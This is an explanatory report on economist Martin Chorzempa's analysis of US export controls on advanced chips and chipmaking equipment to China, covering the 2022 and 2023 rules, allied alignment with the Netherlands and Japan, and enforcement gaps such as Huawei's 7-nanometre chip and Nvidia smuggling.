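# Martin Chorzempa on US chip export controls against China

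## Who Martin Chorzempa is and which rules he analyses

Martin Chorzempa is a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a research institute in Washington. He writes about financial technology and about technology and national security, including the limits the United States has placed since 2022 on selling China advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. He came to the subject through Chinese finance, which he studied at Peking University and at the China Finance 40 Forum, a Beijing think tank. According to his ChinaFile author page, *Martin Chorzempa*, he joined PIIE in 2017, the year he received a master's degree from the Harvard Kennedy School, and became a senior fellow in January 2021. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's speaker biography, *Martin Chorzempa*, gives his current title as Dennis Weatherstone Senior Fellow, held since 2026.

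Most of what follows about Chorzempa's views comes from two sources. The longer one, *New US Export Controls* (Chorzempa and von Daniels, 2023), assessed the American rules five months after they appeared and advised European governments on how to respond. Laura von Daniels heads research on the Americas at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), which published the comment, and its arguments are as much hers as his. The other source is an interview published on 3 December 2026. *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) paraphrased his remarks in the interview, so their exact wording carries less weight than that of the SWP comment. Washington rewrote the rules several times between the two.

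### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules discussed here.

Chorzempa and von Daniels describe three grounds on which the government can restrict an item. The first is the destination country; some goods cannot go to North Korea at all. The second is the end use, such as putting an otherwise ordinary component into a military project. The third is the end user, meaning a particular firm or institution, such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Any one of these grounds is enough to restrict a shipment.

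A licence requirement does not by itself ban an export. Some listed items are exempt from licensing in certain cases, and officials decide on others application by application. In stricter cases BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means an exporter may apply but should expect a refusal. The controls still apply after goods leave the United States, so a German firm that buys a controlled American product may need US permission to resell it to China.

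Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Chorzempa and von Daniels contrast a radiation-hardened chip for nuclear or satellite work, plainly a defence article, with a commercial chip that is sold in electronics shops but may also end up in a weapon. Controls on commercial chips are harder to enforce and block far more ordinary trade.

The Entity List, the main tool aimed at end users, names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods or technology. To list an organisation, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury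 where appropriate, adds organisations by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

The foreign direct product rule reaches further still, extending US control to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, even when they contain no American parts. For example, a factory in Taiwan can require a US licence to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese customer if its essential machinery derives from specified US technology. The government had used a version of the rule against Huawei in 2020. The rule works because American firms sit at chokepoints, steps in the supply chain that one country or a few firms dominate. Chorzempa and von Daniels put the US share of the world market in chipmaking equipment at 42 per cent, and say that American firms supply almost all chip design tools.

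### The October 2022 controls

Before 2022, the US government relied mostly on restricting exports to firms it named on lists. Chorzempa and von Daniels criticised this as a game of whack-a-mole, because tens of thousands of Chinese companies hold licences to supply the military and few of them were on any American list. The rules of 7 October 2022 kept the lists but added controls that apply to China as a whole and depend on what a chip or a factory can do.

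The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a military reason for the rules. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), said they would restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military applications. The rule itself lists the uses that worried officials, including the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, faster military decisions, autonomous systems and the surveillance of citizens.

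Chorzempa and von Daniels read the aim more broadly. A Chinese industry able to make its own advanced chips would supply China's military, but also displace producers abroad and "neuter US leverage". They discuss the rules alongside a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors. The military aim and the broader one need different tests, because a control could preserve an American lead in AI but have little effect on the Chinese armed forces, most of whose equipment does not need the newest chips.

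The first part of the rules covers chips for artificial intelligence and supercomputing. A chip needed a licence for China if it passed two thresholds at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting traffic in both directions.
- Its processing score reached 4,800. The score multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

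A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The rules tested data exchange because developers train large AI models on many chips working together, and a slow link between chips leaves processors idle. BIS expected the new chip requirements to add about 1,600 licence applications a year, most of them facing a presumption of denial.

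BIS created a separate control for supercomputers, which it defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Exporters needed a licence for an item covered by the control if they knew it would go into such a machine in China. New foreign direct product rules extended the chip and supercomputer controls to goods made abroad, and BIS applied a similar rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. They included the National University of Defense Technology, several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

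Chipmaking equipment is the subject of the second part. BIS put certain advanced machines on its control list, and it also restricted supplies of any kind, if they fell under US rules, to Chinese factories working above a set technical level. The Bureau of Industry and Security drew the line separately for three types of chip:

- logic chips, which do the processing, of the 16- or 14-nanometre class or below, where these use transistors that stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat;
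- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the cells are packed) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

For logic chips, a smaller figure means a more advanced generation. Applications to supply a factory beyond the technology threshold faced a presumption of denial if the factory was Chinese-owned, and case-by-case review if a multinational owned it. BIS also required licences for items that would help China build its own chipmaking machines, and issued a temporary licence that let some manufacturing in China continue for products meant for customers elsewhere.

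The third part required a "US person", broadly an American citizen, permanent resident or company, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of chips at Chinese factories above the same technical level. Earlier law had mostly restricted such help only when the person knew that it served a prohibited purpose, such as a missile programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to turn commercial technology to military use, had made that knowledge too hard to get. The new requirement applied even when nobody could tell what the chips were for, and it could cover an American engineer working with equipment that contained nothing American. Chorzempa and von Daniels are less sure of the premise, citing careful studies suggesting that the fusion policy has had limited success in enlisting private firms. They accept,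 though, that blurred lines between state and business make a Chinese customer's motives harder to judge.

The equipment controls took effect at once, the limits on US persons on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October. Chorzempa and von Daniels counted 139 pages of rules and attributed the length largely to an effort to keep the controls narrow, since the US government wanted to stop the most advanced chips without disrupting supplies of older ones. They warned that firms that misunderstand complicated rules may break them by accident, and that others may leave the market to avoid the legal risk.

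### The A800, the H800 and the October 2023 update

Narrow rules created a different problem with Nvidia, the American designer of the most widely used AI chips, which understood the rules and designed chips to avoid them. The October 2022 controls covered its two leading data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100. But a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds, one of which was a link between chips of 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering either figure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it made versions for China, the A800 and the H800, with the link cut to 400 gigabytes a second. These chips were legal to sell and kept most of their value for AI work. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI language model.

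The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It announced a revision on 17 October 2023 and published it eight days later in the government's official journal as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed the new tests and applied them to more than 100 chips.

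BIS first dropped the test of interconnect speed. A data-centre chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. That change alone covered the A800 and the H800, because Nvidia had slowed their interconnects but left their processing scores above 4,800.

The processing score, now called total processing performance, was not enough on its own, because a Chinese buyer might combine a larger number of weaker chips, each scoring below 4,800. CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 for this reason. But a threshold of 1,600 alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer graphics cards for games, which the government did not want to control.

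So BIS added a measure of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic silicon. Newer designs and manufacturing methods fit more processing into the same space, so the ratio is a rough sign of how modern a chip is. For example, an imaginary data-centre chip that scores 3,000 with 500 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6 and needs a full licence. With the same score and 750 square millimetres, its density would be 4, which would put it in a category with lighter requirements. Designers can still get below the threshold, but only by making a chip larger or less powerful.

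The remaining test asks whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Officials can look for features that only a data centre would need, or read the company's advertising. Chips for other uses face lighter restrictions, even when they are powerful. The tests combine as follows for exports to China.

| Type of chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement for China |
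|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence, usually refused |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, usually refused |
| Data centre | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Expedited licence |
| Data centre | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Expedited licence |
| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Expedited licence |

An exporter seeking an expedited licence applies to BIS at least 25 days before shipping. This process covers Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. Exporters cannot avoid the controls by mounting several small chips on one circuit board, because BIS counts the performance of the whole board.

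The update also extended the 2022 chip controls, which had applied only to China and Macau, to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. This was partly to stop chips from reaching China through those countries. For the first time, BIS also considered where a buyer has its headquarters. CSET gives the example of an H100 going to Saudi Arabia. BIS would probably refuse a licence if the customer were a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably grant one to a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud. A Tencent subsidiary in Germany would also need a licence, and officials would consider its application on the merits.

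Another route ran through foreign chip factories. A Chinese company could design an advanced chip with American software and send the file to a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan. BIS had restricted such files in 2022, and the rule now covered designers headquartered in any country under a US arms embargo, wherever they worked. Factories cannot screen a file for performance and density, so they depend largely on what customers tell them. BIS therefore gave them a warning sign, which is a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. A factory that sees one must investigate before going ahead.

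A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could still rent time on one from a foreign cloud provider. CSET expected BIS to address this gap next.

### Later changes

- **December 2024:** BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. The rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
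- **2025:** BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to fit the 2023 thresholds. In August it approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds, the Congressional Research Service reports.
- **January 2026:** BIS issued a rule on exports to China of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip.
- **November 2026:** BIS brought in a licence requirement aimed at data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients.

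## Why he argues that controls need allies

The United States issued the October 2022 controls before any ally had committed to matching them. Earlier that year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and 37 other countries had together imposed similar export controls on Russia. Chorzempa and von Daniels open their comment with this contrast and conclude that a country acting alone cannot keep dual-use technology from China.

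### The argument and the satellite precedent

Chorzempa argues that controls need allies because the United States still dominates only a few technologies. In the early Cold War, it produced many of the most advanced ones on its own, so it could control them without help. Even in chipmaking equipment, an area of American strength, it has only 42 per cent of the world market, and firms elsewhere have the rest.

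Market share is only a rough guide to whether a control will work. A control's success depends on whether a Chinese factory can find a good substitute for the particular tool it has lost. There is mostly no good substitute for American chip design software. The dominant supplier of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, is the Dutch company ASML. Megan Hogan, then a junior fellow at Chorzempa's own institute, PIIE, wrote in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress* (2023) that ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and a near monopoly on the older deep ultraviolet type.

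If a foreign firm sells an equivalent product, an American ban shifts the sale to that firm and China still gets the goods. In the worst case Chorzempa and von Daniels describe, the foreign seller uses the revenue to outcompete American companies. Foreign buyers can also resell American goods to China without US permission. US officials carry out "end-use checks" to see whether goods have stayed where they should, but they have limited capacity and depend on local authorities. The US therefore needs other governments to restrain rival suppliers and to help track American exports.

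More recent evidence on substitution comes from a survey of American exporters waiting for licences, published in August 2026 by their trade association, the US-China Business Council. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of the firms with long delays said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. These firms want faster licences, so they have a reason to stress foreign competition. The survey also included industrial manufacturers, so the figure may be a poor guide to the most advanced chips.

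The last step in the argument is that a firm unable to export to China must either move production out of the United States or lose revenue that pays for its research. Chorzempa and von Daniels add that firms can also lose sales of goods that the controls do not cover. In a survey they cite, 45 per cent of American firms in China reported losing sales because customers feared that the US government would cut off critical components.

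Their historical example is the satellite industry. In 1999 the United States placed stricter controls on satellites than other countries did, and over the next decade its share of the market fell from 73 to 25 per cent. The US government later concluded that the controls had damaged the country's space industry "while doing nothing to protect" the technology. The case fits the argument well because buyers could turn to suppliers in other countries. But it only compares market share before and after the controls, and other changes in the market over that decade could also have contributed to the fall. It is also a weak guide to how controls affect products that only American firms can make.

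Chorzempa and von Daniels think the United States can justify acting alone if it is the only supplier of a product, or if there is a strong moral reason to refuse a sale, such as when the buyer could use the goods to abuse human rights. Similarly, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits unilateral controls but urges officials to consider dropping those that other countries do not adopt.

### Huawei from 2019 to 2020

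The main example in the comment is Huawei, which makes smartphones and telecoms network equipment. The United States put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, after prosecutors indicted it over its dealings with Iran. More fundamentally, officials also worried about a Chinese company having such a large role in the world's communications.

The listing caused trouble for Washington almost at once. American suppliers stood to lose tens of billions of dollars, while their foreign competitors could keep selling to Huawei. Networks around the world already used Huawei equipment, and many governments would have blamed the United States if the company could no longer service it. The Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that let some shipments continue while officials considered what to do.

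Meanwhile, other suppliers filled the gap. Firms that manufactured outside the United States could still sell to Huawei legally. Some of them were American, so the listing gave US companies a reason to move production abroad. It also gave China a new reason to buy elsewhere and build its own industry. Most governments declined to adopt similar controls.

Washington responded in August 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei and its affiliates. This cut Huawei off from most of its other suppliers, because chip factories across East Asia relied on American equipment. Chorzempa and von Daniels judge that the rule seriously hurt Huawei. The company survived, though, and was still building much of Germany's 5G network in March 2023.

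The first half of this story supports their argument, since the listing cost American firms sales that others picked up. The second half is harder to reconcile with it, because the United States closed the gap without a coalition, by extending the reach of its own controls. If it could always do that, it would not need its allies' consent. Chorzempa and von Daniels answer that the rule works in only a few fields and that using it has drawbacks.

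### Why the foreign direct product rule has limits

A foreign factory obeys the rule because it needs American machines or software and cannot risk losing them. If a factory in Asia uses American technology at a single step, and nobody else makes an adequate machine for that step, it has to turn away the forbidden customer. But if a Japanese firm makes an equally good machine, the factory can switch to it and sell to whomever it likes. Overusing the rule encourages this "designing out" of American technology, and each replacement reduces Washington's leverage. Hogan makes the related point that the further controls extend from the most advanced equipment to older technology, the more suppliers China can find outside the United States.

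Chorzempa and von Daniels warn that if allied governments resent American rules on their companies, they may withhold cooperation on other matters or quietly let their firms evade the controls. Tolerating evasion would directly damage the controls, because US officials need those governments' help with checks on the ground.

This kind of resentment has a long precedent. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through an informal body, CoCom. In 1987 American analysts found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators traced them to milling machinery that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in breach of the common rules. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for the China controls, recounts how frustration over weak enforcement led Washington to impose extraterritorial controls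 on its allies, which set off political crises in its alliances. The study predicts that cooperation will be harder this time because the United States has more at stake than its partners in the military contest with China, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in the trade.

Allies may be necessary for controls on widely available goods to work, but they are not sufficient. CoCom was a coalition, and technology still got through. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that poor enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in putting integrated circuits to military use. Chorzempa and von Daniels similarly concede that a coalition of 38 countries neither broke Russia's economy nor ended the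 war.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to align

ASML is the clearest case of an ally holding a chokepoint. In late 2019 the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China. Chorzempa and von Daniels call this an exception at a time when other countries were refusing to follow American controls. It was also unusually effective, because no other company made extreme ultraviolet machines and the Dutch decision alone kept every Chinese chipmaker from buying them.

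But the older deep ultraviolet machines were still on sale. When the October 2022 controls stopped American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese factories, the Netherlands and Japan had no matching rules. The three governments reportedly reached a deal in January 2023. Two months later, Chorzempa and von Daniels wrote only that it would bring "at least some similar controls".

National rules took longer. According to Hogan, Japan issued its rules in May 2023 and they took effect in July, while the Dutch rules date from September. Japanese suppliers could therefore keep selling for about nine months after the American controls, and Dutch suppliers for longer. Purchases in this period may have helped the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which used older lithography machines to make a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei.

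By 2025 the second Trump administration was asking the Netherlands and Japan to do more, by stopping staff of ASML and of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, from maintaining the companies' machines in Chinese factories, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Unlike a ban on new sales, a limit on servicing affects machines that China has already bought. It may also slow China's efforts to build its own machines. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, argues that servicing by American and allied firms speeds the development of Chinese lithography tools that are not yet ready for production.

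Congress then took up the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would make allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, tighten their controls on China or face American restrictions on their chipmaking equipment. The bill is expected to cover the sale and servicing of ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which print finer patterns by placing a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. This description comes from *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Bloomberg and Reuters.

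The Dutch government has fought the bill for months. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as irritated after talks in Washington in June. In late November he told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, Ma reports, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the proposal "extremely unwise" on 2 December. Two days later he announced that his cabinet would write to Congress, as the lower house of parliament had done, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). Congress could adopt the bill in December as part of the annual defence spending act, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on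 chipmaking exports to China* (2026).

The Netherlands already restricts ASML's sales to China, and its dispute with the United States is largely over who decides. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his country must make its own decisions on export controls, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from People's Daily Online, another Chinese state outlet. Dutch and European officials also object on practical grounds that the bill would speed up China's work on rival technology. The dispute is close to what Chorzempa and von Daniels predicted in 2023 about overt threats to allies. But Dutch countermeasures depend on the bill becoming law, so it is too early to count them as a loss of cooperation.

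### The advice to Europe

Chorzempa and von Daniels wrote mainly for European governments, which had treated the controls on Russia as an exception and hesitated to go further. Many, Germany in particular, feared for their trade with China. Chorzempa and von Daniels warn that if Europe stayed out, the United States would go on tightening its rules, some of which already bound European companies, and Europe would give up its chance to influence those rules.

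They propose a bargain in which the EU adopts controls strong enough for Washington to drop the foreign direct product rule on trade between Europe and the United States. The United States set a precedent in 2022, when it exempted members of the coalition against Russia from the version of the rule it applied to Russia. They also want the EU to work with Japan and South Korea. Together, the three could press for decision-making rules that keep the United States from deciding alone which goods to control, and check that the controls do not favour American firms.

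Much of the remaining advice concerns the EU's own procedures. Member states would keep updating their control lists and assess more centrally how each country applies them, so that no government suspects its exporters are losing sales to a laxer neighbour. They would also share more information about how they screen foreign investments, since a Chinese company that cannot import a technology might buy the firm that owns it.

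Europe also needs to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-country forum on arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar keeps a common control list, but each member decides on its own exports. Russia is a member, and its war in Ukraine froze the forum's work. Chorzempa and von Daniels suggest turning the improvised cooperation over Russia into a lasting institution.

They warn that following this advice may lead China to retaliate against the smaller partners. When Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, China detained two Canadians and left the United States alone. The Netherlands and Japan could expect similar treatment for matching American controls.

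Events since then raise a doubt about the proposed bargain, because Washington can change its view of which controls are strong enough. The Netherlands adopted its own controls in 2023, and three years later Congress is considering a bill to override its judgement. But the Dutch acted nationally, while Chorzempa and von Daniels had recommended that the EU, Japan and South Korea use their combined weight.

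### Korea and the Micron gap

South Korea presents a different problem because its chipmakers depend on China for manufacturing as well as sales. Chorzempa examined their position in a July 2023 PIIE brief sponsored by South Korea's finance ministry, according to asiae.co.kr's *'US-China Tech Competition Battlefield'*. The news report puts the Korean firms' share of production in China at about 40 per cent.

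After China restricted sales by Micron, an American maker of memory chips, American politicians and industry figures did not want the Korean firms Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix to take over its customers. Chorzempa doubted that a promise not to do so could work. Memory chips reach buyers through distributors and other channels, so a Korean firm may not know whether a new order replaces one that Micron has lost.

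The market also moves in cycles, which makes it hard to choose a baseline. Suppose a company sold 100 million chips in China during a slump and 130 million in the recovery. The extra 30 million might be business Micron lost or ordinary growth, depending on which earlier period the governments chose for comparison.

Refusing orders would also have been expensive, because the memory market was weak in 2023. Chorzempa contrasted the Korean companies with ASML, which had enough customers outside China not to fear a fall in revenue. The companies could also have faced antitrust suits for collusion if they agreed among themselves to keep their market shares unchanged, so the governments would have to make the agreement.

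He argued that the American controls had also helped Korea, by keeping advanced equipment from the Chinese competitors of Samsung and SK Hynix. He added that profiting from a conflict between great powers carries serious risks, and he urged a long-term solution. An ally can therefore gain from one part of the American policy while finding another part almost impossible to carry out, even if its government is willing.

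### The case for acting first

Chorzempa and von Daniels accept that a country acting alone, or with a few others, can impose more controls and adopt them faster. A wide coalition leaves China fewer alternative suppliers but takes longer to build, which gives Chinese firms time to stockpile. Unilateral action can also do severe damage. In 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American technology. ZTE depended on that technology so heavily that the ban amounted to a "corporate death sentence", and the United States lifted it only after a deal between Presidents Trump and Xi.

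Acting first may also help Washington persuade allies to join. Once an American rule covers foreign companies, Washington can offer their governments an exemption, as it did with members of the Russia coalition. The October 2022 controls seem to follow this pattern, since the deal with the Netherlands and Japan came about three months later. The MATCH Act takes the same approach more openly. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also want Washington to rally its partners, so part of the disagreement is over method.

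The timing does not prove that pressure produced the 2023 deal. The Dutch had already blocked ASML's best machines in 2019, before the United States used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made European governments more willing to use export controls. The gain in speed also varied by product. An American rule could stop legal sales of Nvidia's leading AI chips within weeks, but the timing of restrictions on Japanese and Dutch firms' machines depended on when Japan and the Netherlands brought in their own rules.

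## Enforcement gaps and Huawei's 7-nanometre chip

In a March 2023 comment, Chorzempa and von Daniels worried about several obstacles to enforcing export controls: limited checks on goods abroad, lists that miss most of the firms they are meant to cover, commercial products with military uses, and rules too complicated for firms to follow. That August, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than the October 2022 controls were supposed to allow. The comment predates both the phone and the October 2023 update to the controls, so applying its arguments to either is an interpretation that should not be attributed to Chorzempa.

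### Checks, lists and complicated rules

An end-use check can confirm that a machine is where the exporter said it would be, but checks inside China depend on the government that the controls target. Even a successful visit may reveal little about how a machine is used, because many chipmaking machines can produce both permitted and forbidden chips. An inspector who sees a machine making car chips can't tell whether it made forbidden chips earlier.

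Lists can leave out too many companies or include the wrong ones. Chorzempa and von Daniels counted around 150 Chinese firms that the Biden administration had added to the Entity List, compared with the tens of thousands licensed to supply China's military. The government also wrongly put Xiaomi, which makes phones and other consumer goods, on a list of military companies, then reversed the decision after a US judge called it "arbitrary and capricious". Chorzempa and von Daniels think the listing had already done damage, because almost any Chinese technology company could now expect to be listed next.

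With a rule based on what a product can do, officials don't have to name every customer. But armies now use consumer drones and off-the-shelf chips, so such a rule has to cover goods that most buyers want for ordinary reasons. Officials can write a short rule that blocks a lot of harmless trade, or a narrower one that is as long as the October 2022 rule. Some firms will misread a long rule and export forbidden goods, while others will give up lawful sales to avoid dealing with it. Chorzempa and von Daniels give no figures for how often either happens, so their argument about complexity is a prediction from firms' incentives.

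It also leaves out firms that understand the rule and design products just below its thresholds, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, chipmakers could also understate the speed of a chip's connections or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that buyers could raise later. The October 2023 update dropped the speed test, but the tests that replaced it, which CSET analysed, made the rule broader and more complicated.

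### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the phone while Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. According to CSIS, the company was returning to 5G smartphones after US controls had effectively cut it off from the technology. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the main processor, the Kirin 9000s. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the chip and classed the chip as 7-nanometre.

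SMIC had gone well past the 16- or 14-nanometre line in the October 2022 controls, and it had done so without extreme ultraviolet machines.

"7-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation, and no part of the chip needs to measure seven nanometres. What matters for lithography is how closely a machine can print lines. Engineers estimate the limit for a single exposure as

R = k × λ / NA

Here R is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The factor k covers the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines. An immersion deep ultraviolet machine uses 193-nanometre light and has an NA of 1.35, so R is at least about 36 nanometres. Its lines must therefore be at least 72 nanometres apart, but the finest wiring on a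 typical 7-nanometre chip has a spacing of about 40 nanometres.

SMIC got around the limit by patterning the same layer more than once, according to the asset manager Columbia Threadneedle. In the simplest version, a factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, then prints and etches the lines in between. In another, it deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and removes the line itself, leaving two narrow ridges in place of one. Both methods were publicly known, and Taiwan's TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips with deep ultraviolet machines several years earlier.

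Each extra pass takes up time on an expensive machine and adds more coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. It also gives dust, or a misalignment of a few nanometres, another chance to ruin a chip. Suppose each critical step spoils 1 per cent of the chips. About 90 per cent would survive ten such steps, but only 67 per cent would survive forty. The share that works is the yield, and it feeds directly into the price:

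cost per working chip = cost of the wafer / (chips on the wafer × yield)

As a hypothetical example, if repeated patterning raised the cost of a wafer by half and cut the yield from 80 to 40 per cent, each working chip would cost three times as much. A high cost may matter less to Huawei than to most phone makers, because the controls left it few other places to buy such a chip.

### Old tools, loose licences or broken rules

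The method doesn't explain how SMIC obtained the machines, or whether it could lawfully use them to supply Huawei. It may already have had most of what it needed. Columbia Threadneedle points out that in 2022 TechInsights had reported a 7-nanometre SMIC chip for mining bitcoin. That report came out in July, about three months before the October controls, so SMIC had at least a working process by then. SMIC could also keep buying Dutch and Japanese machines until those countries' own rules took effect in 2023. If so, the controls came too late, and better enforcement would not have stopped the phone.

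Douglas Fuller, a scholar of China's chip industry, instead blames loose licensing. The United States had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres or below. That test is weak because repeated patterning lets a factory use many of the same machines for 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. An exporter could have had a valid licence for equipment later used to make the Kirin 9000s.

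The remaining possibility is that somebody broke the law. Even if SMIC bought every machine legally, it could still have needed a US licence to make this chip for Huawei, because Washington had applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020. In March 2024 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, whether SMIC had violated US controls. Estevez stopped well short of a finding and answered "potentially", the South China Morning Post reported.

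All three explanations could be partly true, though the timing of the bitcoin chip makes the first hard to dismiss. They also call for different remedies. Stricter licensing would not affect machines already in Shanghai, for example, but limits on servicing them might.

The phone supports Chorzempa and von Daniels's worries about dual-use equipment and about how little a check on a machine's location can prove. It gives little support to their worry that lists lag behind their targets, because both Huawei and SMIC were already on the Entity List. There is also little sign that anyone misunderstood a complicated rule.

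US officials mostly replied that the chip mattered less than it seemed. The Commerce Department first called it a "purported 7nm chip" and said its restrictions had "knocked Huawei down", according to *All Eyes on Phones* in the trade newsletter WTTL. Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that there was "no evidence" China could make such chips at scale. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* largely agreed. It described the phone as evidence of cracks in the controls but said they had still limited how many advanced chips China could make in the near term.

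BIS began looking into the chip that month and later gave lawmakers some of its findings. Officials doubted that SMIC could make enough chips for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. The article notes that Huawei's plan to sell tens of millions of smartphones in 2023 and 2024 is a reason to question that doubt.

In April 2024 TechInsights opened Huawei's next phone, the Pura 70, and found a newer processor. The firm had "high confidence" that SMIC had made the chip with an improved 7-nanometre process, Fortune (2024) reported. A second phone makes it hard to treat the first as a one-off. The teardown doesn't show SMIC's yields, so the officials could still have been right about cost.

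### Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia

China can also get advanced chips without making them. Newsday's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a black market in Nvidia chips that developed after the first restrictions in 2022. In 2025 investigators in Texas broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with a fake company's. That December, the Justice Department described an attempt to export H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, according to The Vibes (2025). In 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars.

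Singapore's authorities also arrested nine people and charged three over a $390 million fraud involving the alleged sale of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia, Evertiq (2025) reported. Arrests and charges are a poor measure of the whole trade because they leave out whatever officials missed. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that the trade exists. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers containing his company's chips into China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

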